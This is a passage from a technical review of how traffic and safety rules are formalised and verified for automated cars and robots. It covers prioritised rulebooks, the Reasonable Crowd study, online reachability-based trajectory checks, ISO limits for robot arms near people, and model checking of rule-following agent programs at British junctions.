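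Lawyers have to find that kind of error, and most of them cannot read temporal logic. In the Munich method they review the plain sentence from the second step, which can catch misreadings of the statute but not mistakes in the predicates or thresholds that come later. They could also judge short scenes close to each threshold, such as the lorry at 30 km/h on an empty motorway or the driver who waits two seconds at a stop sign, and engineers would then compare their verdicts with the formula's results. Where the lawyers disagree with each other, a court or the legislature would have to settle the number, as a court in Zweibrücken did in 2009 for overtaking lorries.

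## Rulebooks: ranking rules that cannot all be obeyed

A lorry has parked partly in the lane of a two-way road, beside a solid white line, and an automated car comes up behind it. The car can get past only by crossing the line or by driving very close to the lorry. If its software treats the rules against both as absolute, the car obeys them by waiting until the lorry's driver comes back, which holds up the traffic behind it.

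Some of these conflicts disappear once engineers write the law's exceptions into the formula. British law, for example, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. But no legislature can foresee every conflict, and sometimes every option left to a car breaks some rule.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed the rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority, for cases where a car cannot obey every rule. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, and used rulebooks in its vehicles. Even when every option is bad, a rulebook requires the car to take the least bad one.

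### Scoring a violation

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each trajectory a violation score. A trajectory here means the movement of the car and everyone around it. A score of zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. Engineers can derive the score from STL robustness or use any other measure.

The score matters most once the car has to break the rule. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit gives any speeding a score of 1, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly has no reason to choose 46 km/h over 90 km/h. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, so that four seconds at up to 55 km/h score 40. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

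### Comparing two trajectories

The rulebook ranks trajectories by a single definition. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better. In symbols, with r(x) for the score of x under rule r:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

When the rules form a single ranked list, the top rule decides, and each lower rule matters only if the scores on all the rules above it are equal.

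In the lorry example, suppose there are 2.1 m between the lorry and the line, the car is 1.8 m wide, and the clearance rule asks for 1 m between car and lorry. No one is coming the other way. The car has three options:

| Trajectory | Blocked (1 = yes) | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
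| Swing out over the line | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The scores stay the same whatever the ranking, but the best trajectory does not:

| Ranking, highest first | Best trajectory |
|---|---|
| Line, clearance, blockage | Wait |
| Blockage, clearance, line | Swing out |
| Blockage, line, clearance | Squeeze past |
| Blockage first, the other two unranked | Squeeze past or swing out |

The second ranking places the clearance rule above the line rule. It therefore favours swinging out, which scores better than squeezing past on clearance but worse on the line rule. Reversing these two priorities reverses the choice. Censi and colleagues obtained the same switch when they ran their planner with two such rulebooks and a stationary vehicle to overtake.

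In the last ranking, clearance and line are incomparable, meaning that neither outranks the other but they are not equal. Squeezing past is worse on clearance and swinging out is worse on the line, and neither option makes up for this by doing better on a higher-ranked rule. Both options rank above waiting, but the rulebook does not rank one above the other. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a specification can leave open whatever its writers don't care about. The developers then fill the gaps until the car always has a definite choice.

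Minimum-violation planning searches for the best-ranked trajectory instead of rejecting every trajectory that breaks a rule. Researchers had developed it by 2013 for rules in a single ranked list.

### Small breaches of important rules

Many drivers would pass the lorry with the wheels 0.35 m over the line and 0.65 m of clearance. Neither strict ranking selects this compromise, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. The car swings out fully if clearance ranks higher, and does not touch the line if the line rule ranks higher.

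Engineers can get the middle course by giving the two rules equal rank and merging them into one, which the method allows. If the merged score is the sum of the squares, squeezing past and swinging out both score 0.49, and the middle course is chosen because it has the lowest score, about 0.25. But the engineers then have to decide how many centimetres over the line are as bad as losing one centimetre of clearance, a decision the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

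### Ranking fault above the force of a crash

Censi and colleagues also tested a scenario in which the car could not avoid a collision. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 m to stop.

When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. A second rulebook put avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The car then stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving on the wrong side. With these numbers, it would still have been moving at about 4 m/s on impact.

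Censi and colleagues say this rulebook fully captures the idea of RSS. That seems too generous, since RSS also defines the distances that keep a car out of such situations. The second rulebook may be right to protect people driving lawfully in the other lane. But it allows a harder impact so that someone else is to blame, and the people in the vehicles had no say in that choice.

### Relaxing the lowest-ranked rules first

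A car needs a controller to turn a ranking of rules into steering. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents one that stays within the vehicle's physical limits. The paper sorts the rules into classes, with equal priority within each class and a strict order between classes, so any two rules can be compared.

Their comparison is also coarser than the original one because it uses only the highest-ranked class that each trajectory violates. Two trajectories that break the same top rule equally badly count as equivalent, even if one also breaks several lower-ranked rules.

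The controller turns each rule into a control barrier function, which yields a condition on steering and acceleration. As long as the car meets this condition, it obeys the rule. At every time step, the controller searches for the gentlest steering and acceleration that meet all the conditions. If it finds none at some point in the drive, it starts again with the lowest class of rules relaxed, so that the car may break them but incurs a penalty.

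With three classes of rules, numbered from the lowest priority up, the controller first tries to obey them all. If it can't, it relaxes class 1, then class 2 alone, then classes 1 and 2 together, and only then class 3, stopping at the first attempt that works. With N classes, it makes up to 2ᴺ attempts.

Each optimisation usually takes less than 0.01 s. A ten-second drive at ten steps a second requires 100 optimisations, so each attempt takes up to one second. Three priority classes allow eight attempts, which take at most eight seconds in total. Censi and colleagues expected a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore to contain about 200 rules in a dozen priority classes. That would allow 4,096 attempts, which could take more than an hour, although several processors can share the work.

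This version also requires advance knowledge of how everyone else will move, so it suits analysis of recorded or simulated drives. A longer version of the paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds a method for use on the road. It plans a short way ahead and uses only what the car's sensors detect. Each step takes more computation, but the car avoids many of the repeated attempts.

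The lorry problem recurred in one test scenario, where a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car that blocked the lane. The ranking put the minimum-speed rule at the bottom, so the controller relaxed that rule first and stopped behind the car. By the definition, no trajectory could be better. Xiao and colleagues remarked that this "might not be a desirable behavior" and relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well, which the ranking did not call for.

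Any ranking that puts progress below lane keeping will have this effect. Censi and colleagues rank blockage highest in their example of an obstacle in the road, but they put progress near the bottom in their sketch of a taxi rulebook.

Xiao and colleagues also use the controller to judge trajectories. A trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. One trajectory broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation score of 0.682, and failed because the controller found one that scored 0.539. Hardly any human driver would pass such a test, and Xiao and colleagues expect an "undesirably high failure rate". They suggest adding a provisional pass for near misses.

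### What 65 drivers found reasonable

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook matches ordinary people's judgements of driving. The researchers were mostly from Motional, the company that grew out of nuTonomy. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios, showed participants pairs of drives through the same scenario, and asked which driving was more reasonable. The 65 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

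Participants often disagreed. More than 90% of them chose the same drive on only 763 pairs (45%), and on 180 pairs the split was no wider than 60 to 40. The researchers combined the judgements into one verdict for each pair, and the median participant agreed with these verdicts 84.1% of the time. This figure is the natural benchmark for a rulebook, although it is slightly too high because each participant's own choices count towards the verdicts.

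Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one option had more clearance on the left and the other had more on the right. On the rest, its ranking matched the crowd's 78.9% of the time. A small decision tree then filled in the missing comparisons, and the table compares the completed rulebook with models trained on the judgements.

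| Method | All pairs | Pairs with the most agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |

The second column matters more because no method can do much better than chance when people are evenly split. But the rulebook also disagreed with the crowd on about one in eight of the clearest cases.

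One of these cases resembles the lorry example. The first drive passed far too close to a vehicle on the right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. In the rulebook, staying on the correct side outranked keeping clear of other vehicles, so the first drive ranked higher, but all 14 participants chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

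The trained models made a different kind of mistake, and an average score doesn't show how serious it is. Both the random forest and logistic regression ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle. The rulebook can't produce this ranking because its top rule forbids it, and 29 of 34 participants agreed with the rulebook.

The study covers only sunny weather and roads without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. The participants judged what looked reasonable on a screen, which may differ from what the law requires.

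### One ranking for every situation?

The 19 rules in *ScenicRules*, the 2026 benchmark, can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so *ScenicRules* sorts them into seven groups and ranks the groups. This rulebook matched the crowd's verdicts 80.9% of the time.

When the researchers reordered the groups separately for each scenario, agreement rose to 86.0%. They apparently chose these orders using the same judgements they then tried to match, so the figure shows the most that reordering could achieve on these scenarios and does not predict agreement on new ones. Even the best orders failed to match the other 14% of verdicts, so that disagreement must come from the rules themselves or from noise in human judgement.

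In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default rulebook ranked changing lanes to restore the distance above holding course. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had reduced the distance themselves. The clearance rule does not account for this because it measures only how close the pedestrians are.

Small changes in a rule's definition matter too. The default rule for staying on the correct side of the road applies to the car's whole body. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, the preferred option changed in 69 pairs, although the rulebook's ranking stayed the same.

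*ScenicRules* also uses the ranking to measure how badly driving software fails. Each rule gets a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, so in a single ranked list one broken rule counts for more than all the lower ones together. In simulated near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, a hand-programmed driver broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs and a trained one in 96.5%. Their weighted failure scores differed more, averaging 0.470 for the hand-programmed driver and 0.252 for the trained one on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights don't reflect how far a car broke each rule.

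*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) applies rulebooks to predictive control in real time, where thousands of repeated attempts would take too long.

### Who decides the order

A company that writes a rulebook decides whether its cars should choose a more severe crash over a less severe one for which they would be at fault, and how much danger to others justifies breaking a traffic law. These are ethical and legal questions that engineers have no special authority to answer. A ranking also can't make a violation lawful, so a police officer who stops a car for crossing the line does not have to excuse it because its rulebook ranks clearance higher.

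The usual reply is that the design of every automated car settles these questions somehow, and in a rulebook the answers are at least written down. Many benchmarks instead add up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, and it is hard to tell from the weights whether enough comfort could outweigh a collision. In a rulebook, anyone can see which rule decided a case and propose a different order.

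This is a good argument for rulebooks over weights, but it answers the objection only if people outside the company can read the rulebook. Censi and colleagues say their published examples are illustrations, not the exact specification in nuTonomy's cars. They also think national and global regulations should set priorities about safety and liability, after an informed public debate. As of 2023, Mehdipour and colleagues saw no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow ranked rules.

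A regulator could publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers refine it by ranking rules it had left unranked, merging rules of equal rank, or adding new rules below all the others. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook. The regulator would also have to specify how violations are scored, since a manufacturer that could redefine "on the correct side of the road" could change the car's choices without changing the ranking.

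Without a published rulebook, outsiders must infer the priorities from what the car does. *ScenicRules* describes a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interprets this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The software may equally have been avoiding a loss of grip, which would make the manoeuvre a safety decision.

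## Checking every planned movement before it is carried out

Even the plan that a rulebook ranks highest may end in a collision if another driver does something unexpected. Engineers can't check every traffic situation in advance, because no two are exactly alike. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore proposed that the car verify each planned trajectory while driving.

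Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) published such a method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, their software calculates every movement that other road users could make within the traffic rules over the next three to six seconds. The car may follow a route only if it is free of foreseeable collisions and the software has found an emergency manoeuvre to go with it. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes an earlier trial of a forerunner on a test car in Pittsburgh.

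### Everywhere the other car could be

The first step is to calculate a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position that person or vehicle could occupy within a given time. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, assume by default that a car accelerates and brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and exceeds the speed limit by no more than 20%. Above 7 m/s, limited engine power reduces the acceleration further. For an oncoming car driving at the 50 km/h speed limit, these assumptions give the following distances.

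| Time (s) | Shortest distance travelled (m) | At constant speed (m) | Longest distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 27.8 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 41.7 | 49.0 |

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left and needs three seconds to clear the oncoming lane. If the other car is 45 m from the point where their paths cross and keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can complete the turn with about 3 m to spare. But the other car could accelerate and cover 49 m in that time, so the software rejects the turn. It would accept the turn if the other car were 55 m away.

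An exact model of a car would take too long to compute, so the software uses several simple models that can do more than a real car. In one, the car is a point that can accelerate equally well in any direction. Each model gives an area that is too large but includes everywhere the real car could go, so the overlap of these areas also includes everywhere it could go. In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the real movements always stayed inside the predicted areas.

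The car also has to allow for road users it can't see. Wherever a lane or footpath crosses the edge of its field of view, the software adds a "phantom" road user if one could affect the car's route. A moving phantom may have any speed that the assumptions permit there. At a simulated junction in Munich, with a sensor range of 33 m and several vehicles blocking the view, the software created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

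### A plan with a way out

The car's ordinary planning software produces an intended trajectory that is meant to be comfortable and considers only what others will most likely do. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, check this trajectory against the reachable sets. Their method finds the last moment at which the car could still leave the trajectory and avoid every set. It then plans a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment and brings the car to a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The car may start on the intended trajectory only if the part up to that moment and the fail-safe trajectory both pass the check.

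In the left-turn example, the car can therefore keep moving towards the junction even though the whole turn has failed the check, because it can still stop before the oncoming lane. The software checks again a fraction of a second later. If the other car has gone by or slowed down, the turn passes the check and the turning car never uses the emergency stop.

The proof is by induction, like the one for RSS. The car begins at a standstill and stays there until a plan is verified. After that, each cycle either produces a new verified plan or leaves the car with the previous one, which ends safely.

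A fail-safe trajectory can involve swerving as well as braking. Under the limits Pek and Althoff set for their test car, a car travelling at 12.5 m/s needs about 23 m to brake for a stationary obstacle but only 15 m to swerve into the next lane. The software tries braking first because passengers prefer it.

The checks and fail-safe plans do not depend on how the intended trajectory was produced. Pek and Althoff demonstrated this with a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar safeguards to a large language model that makes the driving decisions.

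### Legal safety

Koschi and Althoff use the term legal safety to mean that an automated vehicle does not cause any accident. The proof shows that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as everyone else follows the rules the software assumes. Besides the limits on speed and acceleration, these rules require other vehicles to stay on the road, not to reverse and not to use the oncoming lane. Other drivers must also respect the ego vehicle's right of way and keep a safe distance when following it or merging in front of it.

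If the software allowed for any behaviour by other road users, the car could never set off. An oncoming car that accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² crosses a 3.5 m lane in less than a second, so no plan for meeting traffic on a two-lane road would pass the check. Stopping would not pass either, because another vehicle can drive into a stationary car. The software would reject every fail-safe trajectory because none could end in a safe state.

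Koschi and Althoff argue convincingly that a guarantee that assumes others drive legally is better than no guarantee. Such a guarantee does not cover every danger, however. In an interview with Inverse, Pek described the car as "100 percent safe against legal safety", which excludes malicious driving, such as deliberately steering into traffic.

Pek and Althoff go further and claim that, if a collision happens anyway, they can "verifiably argue" that another road user broke the traffic rules. But some of the assumptions are not traffic rules. The software's default limits for pedestrians are an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a speed of 2 m/s. Koschi and Althoff cite ISO 13855, a standard on safeguards around machinery, for the 2 m/s limit. A child who starts to run on a zebra crossing breaks no law, but if she accelerates at 3 m/s², she covers 1.5 m in the first second, three times as far as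 the software predicted.

Pek and Althoff use even lower acceleration limits in their own experiments, 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians and 5 m/s² for vehicles. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency is driving lawfully but exceeds the vehicle limit. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that the size of the reachable sets depends on how aggressive engineers believe other drivers are.

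### When another driver breaks a rule

In every cycle, the software compares each road user's measured movement with its assumptions. If a road user has broken an assumption, the software loosens or drops it for that road user alone. For example, if a car is driving at 72 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h, the software raises the top speed it assumes for that car to 77 km/h. Once a car has left the road, the software assumes the car could go anywhere its acceleration allows.

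If the larger set rules out the ego vehicle's next plan, the vehicle carries out its fail-safe trajectory. But the software verified that trajectory under the old assumption, so following it may no longer avoid a collision. Koschi and Althoff suggest that if a collision becomes inevitable, the vehicle should switch to a mode that makes it less severe.

This method works well for speeding, which usually continues for a while. It is much less useful when a driver runs a red light, because by the time the software can observe the violation, there may be no room left to stop.

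In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks on the HighD motorway recordings to predict traffic rule violations. The networks used 1.6 seconds of driving to predict whether a vehicle would break a given rule at each moment of the next four seconds. Their inputs were the vehicles' movements and the robustness of the rule and its predicates, which shows whether a driver is getting closer to a violation.

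| Rule | Share of time in violation | How well the networks predicted violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 36.65% | Well over all four seconds |
| Keep a safe distance | 11.47% | Less well the further ahead they looked |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.02% | Partly for two seconds, then not at all |

The networks did better on safe distance than a program that predicted each vehicle's path and then checked it against the rule. The two methods were equally good on speeding.

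The results are weakest where a warning would be most valuable. Unnecessary braking is rare, so the networks had few examples to learn from, and by definition it has no visible cause from which they could predict it. Gressenbuch and Althoff justify their work by citing red-light running and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly, but motorway recordings contain neither. The predictions also carry no guarantee. The software could use them to widen a reachable set early, but if the network misses a violation, the car is no better protected than before.

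### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, the random planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the hard shoulder. It also swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. In the three experiments that the paper describes in detail, a check took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

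To find out how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in March 2019. A person drove, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving there, and the researchers ran the checks on the driver's inputs afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed. Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

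| Cause | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | – |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | – |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | – |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | – | 33 |
| Numerical failure in the planner | – | 14 |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | – | 7 |
| Total | 47 | 54 |

If the checks were evenly spaced and the drive took the average 23 minutes, the failed checks add up to about 23 seconds. The figure may be too high for an automated car, because an automated planner that kept its distance would avoid many of the justified interventions.

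In the 33 cases in the fourth row, the software's assumptions about other drivers left out the rule that oncoming cars had to give way, so it predicted that they would turn across the BMW's path. This one omission caused more than half of the unjustified interventions.

On the same drives, Koschi and Althoff counted how often road users broke the assumptions. For 31% of the cyclists it detected, the software had to give up the assumption that cyclists stay on the road, and it recorded excessive acceleration for 7% of pedestrians. Most violations came from inaccurate measurements or gaps in the map, and only some from actual misbehaviour.

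For the 2020 study, the team built a virtual test environment from data recorded on drives in Munich. Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents in these simulations without making the car drive worse.

### Missed objects and late answers

The proof assumes that the sensors detect everyone inside the field of view, which is hard to guarantee for cameras that rely on machine learning. If the sensors miss a cyclist there, the software computes no reachable set for her. It also does not put a phantom in her place, because phantoms enter only from the edge of the view.

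Engineers can enlarge the obstacles by a safety margin to allow for errors in the car's own motion. Pek and Althoff mention this option but did not study it, although the test car followed its emergency manoeuvres closely enough to avoid collisions.

If the computation is too slow to give an answer in time, the car continues with its previous plan, which ends in a safe state. Numerical failures in the planner have the same effect, so they lead to needless braking rather than unverified driving. On the Munich drives, predicting the next two seconds took 10 milliseconds on average, but the times varied widely because other programs were using the same processor, a desktop model with 64 GB of memory. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller (2026) tested a planner on the smaller embedded hardware that cars normally use, and still lists integrating active fallback manoeuvres as a challenge.

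### Safe for the car, awkward for everyone else

A fail-safe trajectory can be legally safe and still lead to a collision. When the car brakes in its own lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicle behind, because the law requires that driver to keep a safe distance. Many drivers follow too closely, as the HighD recordings showed. If the car brakes hard for a danger that does not exist and a van hits it from behind, the proof still holds and the van's driver is considered at fault.

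The longest unjustified intervention on the Munich drive would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by 30%. Pek and Althoff expect passengers would not immediately notice. But from 50 km/h, this means braking at an average of 2.4 m/s², and braking harder than 2 m/s² on an empty lane counts as abrupt under the Munich group's own motorway rules.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a different problem, which gentler emergency braking creates. A car that brakes gently takes longer to stop, so the software has to predict further ahead, and the reachable sets grow. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and in 7 seconds at 2 m/s². The oncoming car from the earlier example could be anywhere along 45 m of road after 3.5 seconds, and anywhere along 104 m after 7 seconds. With sets that large, the software would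 reject many harmless plans, and the car would hesitate at every junction. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Robot arms beside people

Workers beside a robot arm have no highway code. They may reach in any direction at any moment, so engineers can assume little more than a top speed. ISO 13855 sets it at 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the standard's formula for the distance between a dangerous machine and a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks them:

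S = K T + C

K is the person's speed, and T is the time the machine takes to stop. C is the distance a hand can get through the curtain before a beam detects it. If the machine stops in 0.5 s and C is 0.13 m, the curtain has to be 0.93 m away for a walking person and 1.13 m for a reaching hand. The formula is harder to apply to a humanoid robot because the robot can walk towards the curtain and its stopping time depends on its balance and stride.

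The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, covers robots that share a workspace with people. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes two of the specification's methods.

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before it can touch anyone, much like passive safety in the proofs for ground robots. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person, reacts within 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 0.2 m before it stops, and in that time the person can walk 0.48 m towards it. The arm therefore needs at least 0.68 m of separation, plus an allowance for sensor error, but a person who hands parts to the robot is constantly closer than that.

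Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person but caps the energy it can transfer. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), ISO/TS 15066 relates this energy to thresholds for pain and injury. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents SARA shield, which uses reachable sets to determine what kinds of contact are possible. A hand that the robot can push away tolerates much more force than one trapped against a table. For each kind of contact, SARA shield verifies that the robot's kinetic energy is below the threshold for the body part it could touch.

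*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used the SARA limits to assess a two-armed robot working in a factory. At 70% of the robot's normal speed, its right arm had a kinetic energy of 0.295 J and its left arm 0.167 J. For comparison, a 1 kg weight moving at 1 m/s has 0.5 J.

| Body part | Limit (J) | Right arm, share of limit | Left arm, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
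| Hand | 0.49 | 60% | 34% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 | 23% | 13% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 | 20% | 11% |
| Chest | 1.60 | 18% | 10% |

The assessment left out the head and face. The robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed to meet the limit for those. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so this implies a limit of roughly 0.11 J, which the right arm exceeded almost threefold. The result is therefore reassuring only if nobody bends down into the robot's workspace. A limit on energy alone also doesn't cover the added danger of a sharp tool.

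Robot arms also stop needlessly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute many of these stops to monitoring software that assumes people move at constant speed. They used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot while the robot stopped, and tested two versions of this method on a UR10e, a common industrial arm. The second version strayed 63% less from the planned path than the first and avoided excessive evasive movements. This figure compares only the two new versions, so it does not show how much either improves on standard industrial software.

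All these calculations require the person's position. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts the positions of people's joints from camera images and gives each joint a region that should contain it with a chosen probability. SARA shield can use these regions as its reachable sets. For the combined system to be certified under ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, engineers must also set an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and that bound must account for times when a hand is outside its predicted region.

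## Rule-following agent programs: road junctions and a care robot

A home-care robot that steers around a woman lying on the kitchen floor and goes on fetching the pasta has made a bad decision, but it has violated none of the collision properties that engineers prove for ground robots. To verify decisions like this one, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues moved them out of the control software into a separate program, called a rational agent, which a model checker can examine by itself (*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2013).

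### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory about the machine or its surroundings, and it may be wrong. A goal is a state the program is meant to bring about, and it becomes an intention once the program selects a plan for it. Each plan consists of a trigger, a condition on the beliefs and a list of actions. These are technical terms and don't imply that the machine has a mind.

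Sensors produce numbers, so another piece of software has to translate them into beliefs. It might turn precise coordinates into the belief that a vehicle is close enough to its planned position.

One of the examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors, square by square. If it has no belief that there is a human in its present square, it records the square as empty and moves to an unchecked one. Dennis and colleagues give a property for such a robot, in which B stands for "believes" and I for "intends":

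B found_human → F (B is_free ∨ I make_free)

The formula means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them. A robot that forms this intention and then fails to shift the rubble satisfies the formula. A robot whose sensor misses the survivor also satisfies it, because the robot never believes it has found anyone.

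### Checking the decision instead of the outcome

A safety property normally has the form G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with:

G B ¬bad

They explain this as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is stricter, since it requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way fits their explanation but violates the formula.

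The purpose of verification here is to show that the agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe option. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee what a machine will bring about in the real world, and that proofs that appear to do so depend on assumptions hidden in a model. The agent also often replaces a human pilot or operator, so certifiers want to know whether it would make the same decisions as that person, given the same information. After an accident, its stored beliefs and goals can show what information it had and what it was trying to achieve.

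This matches moral responsibility fairly well, since blame depends partly on what someone knew. Few people would blame a pilot for landing on a runway that the control tower had wrongly reported clear. But people also blame others for what they failed to notice. A driver who never checks her mirrors has no belief that a cyclist is beside her, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. An agent that similarly fails to look passes the check unless its rules also require it to look.

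The proof doesn't show that the beliefs are true or that the machine carries out the chosen action correctly. Dennis and colleagues leave the machine's execution of the action to a separate analysis of the control system. They say their method complements proofs in tools such as KeYmaera, which treat motion in detail but often reduce complicated decisions to an open choice between actions.

### How the number of cases grows

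The researchers check an agent with AJPF, a model checker that runs the actual program in every possible way instead of searching a model of it. This removes one source of error but is typically much slower. AJPF also needs no detailed model of the surroundings, because it tries every combination of inputs the agent could receive.

The number of combinations of inputs grows quickly. An agent at a junction might receive four yes-or-no inputs: whether there is a stop sign, a pedestrian, another vehicle and a safe gap. That gives 16 combinations at each reading and 4,096 sequences over three readings.

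*Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which uses the same tool, notes that the state space "often explodes" and describes one remedy. If two sequences leave the program in the same state, the checker explores what follows only once. Engineers can also check agents one at a time and then combine the results by deduction. Two agents with 1,000 states each have up to a million joint states, but checking them separately covers only 2,000. Engineers can also rule out some inputs with an explicit assumption, for example that a traffic light is never red and green at once.

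Luckcuck and colleagues list rescue robots, satellites and pilotless aircraft among the systems researchers have checked this way. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explored using the method on a component that predicts the consequences of a robot's possible actions.

### A safe gap at a British junction

The British Highway Code has 14 rules on road junctions, numbered 170 to 183. Gleifer Vaz Alves, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher wrote the first three in linear temporal logic. In 2021 they published a method for verifying an agent against these three rules and applied it to a single agent representing an automated car.

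Part of rule 170 requires drivers to watch for people crossing the road they are turning into and to give way to them. With shortened names, the formula is:

G (watch ∧ cross → give way)

Under the usual operator precedence, this formula means that if the car is watching and someone is crossing, the car gives way. A car that never watches therefore satisfies it. According to the accompanying explanation, watching is always necessary, which would require different brackets, as in watch ∧ (cross → give way).

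Rule 170 also forbids drivers to enter until there is a safe gap. Temporal logic can state when the gap must exist, but in these formulas "safe gap" is a single yes-or-no statement with no further definition. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, therefore introduced Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR), which describes the stretches of road along a car's path. In this logic, "there is free space ahead of car E" is:

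re(E) ⌢ free

Here re(E) is the space that the car occupies, called its reservation. The symbol ⌢, called "chop", divides a stretch of road into two adjoining parts, so the formula describes the car followed by free space. A safe gap is a free stretch whose length ℓ is at least the size that the car needs:

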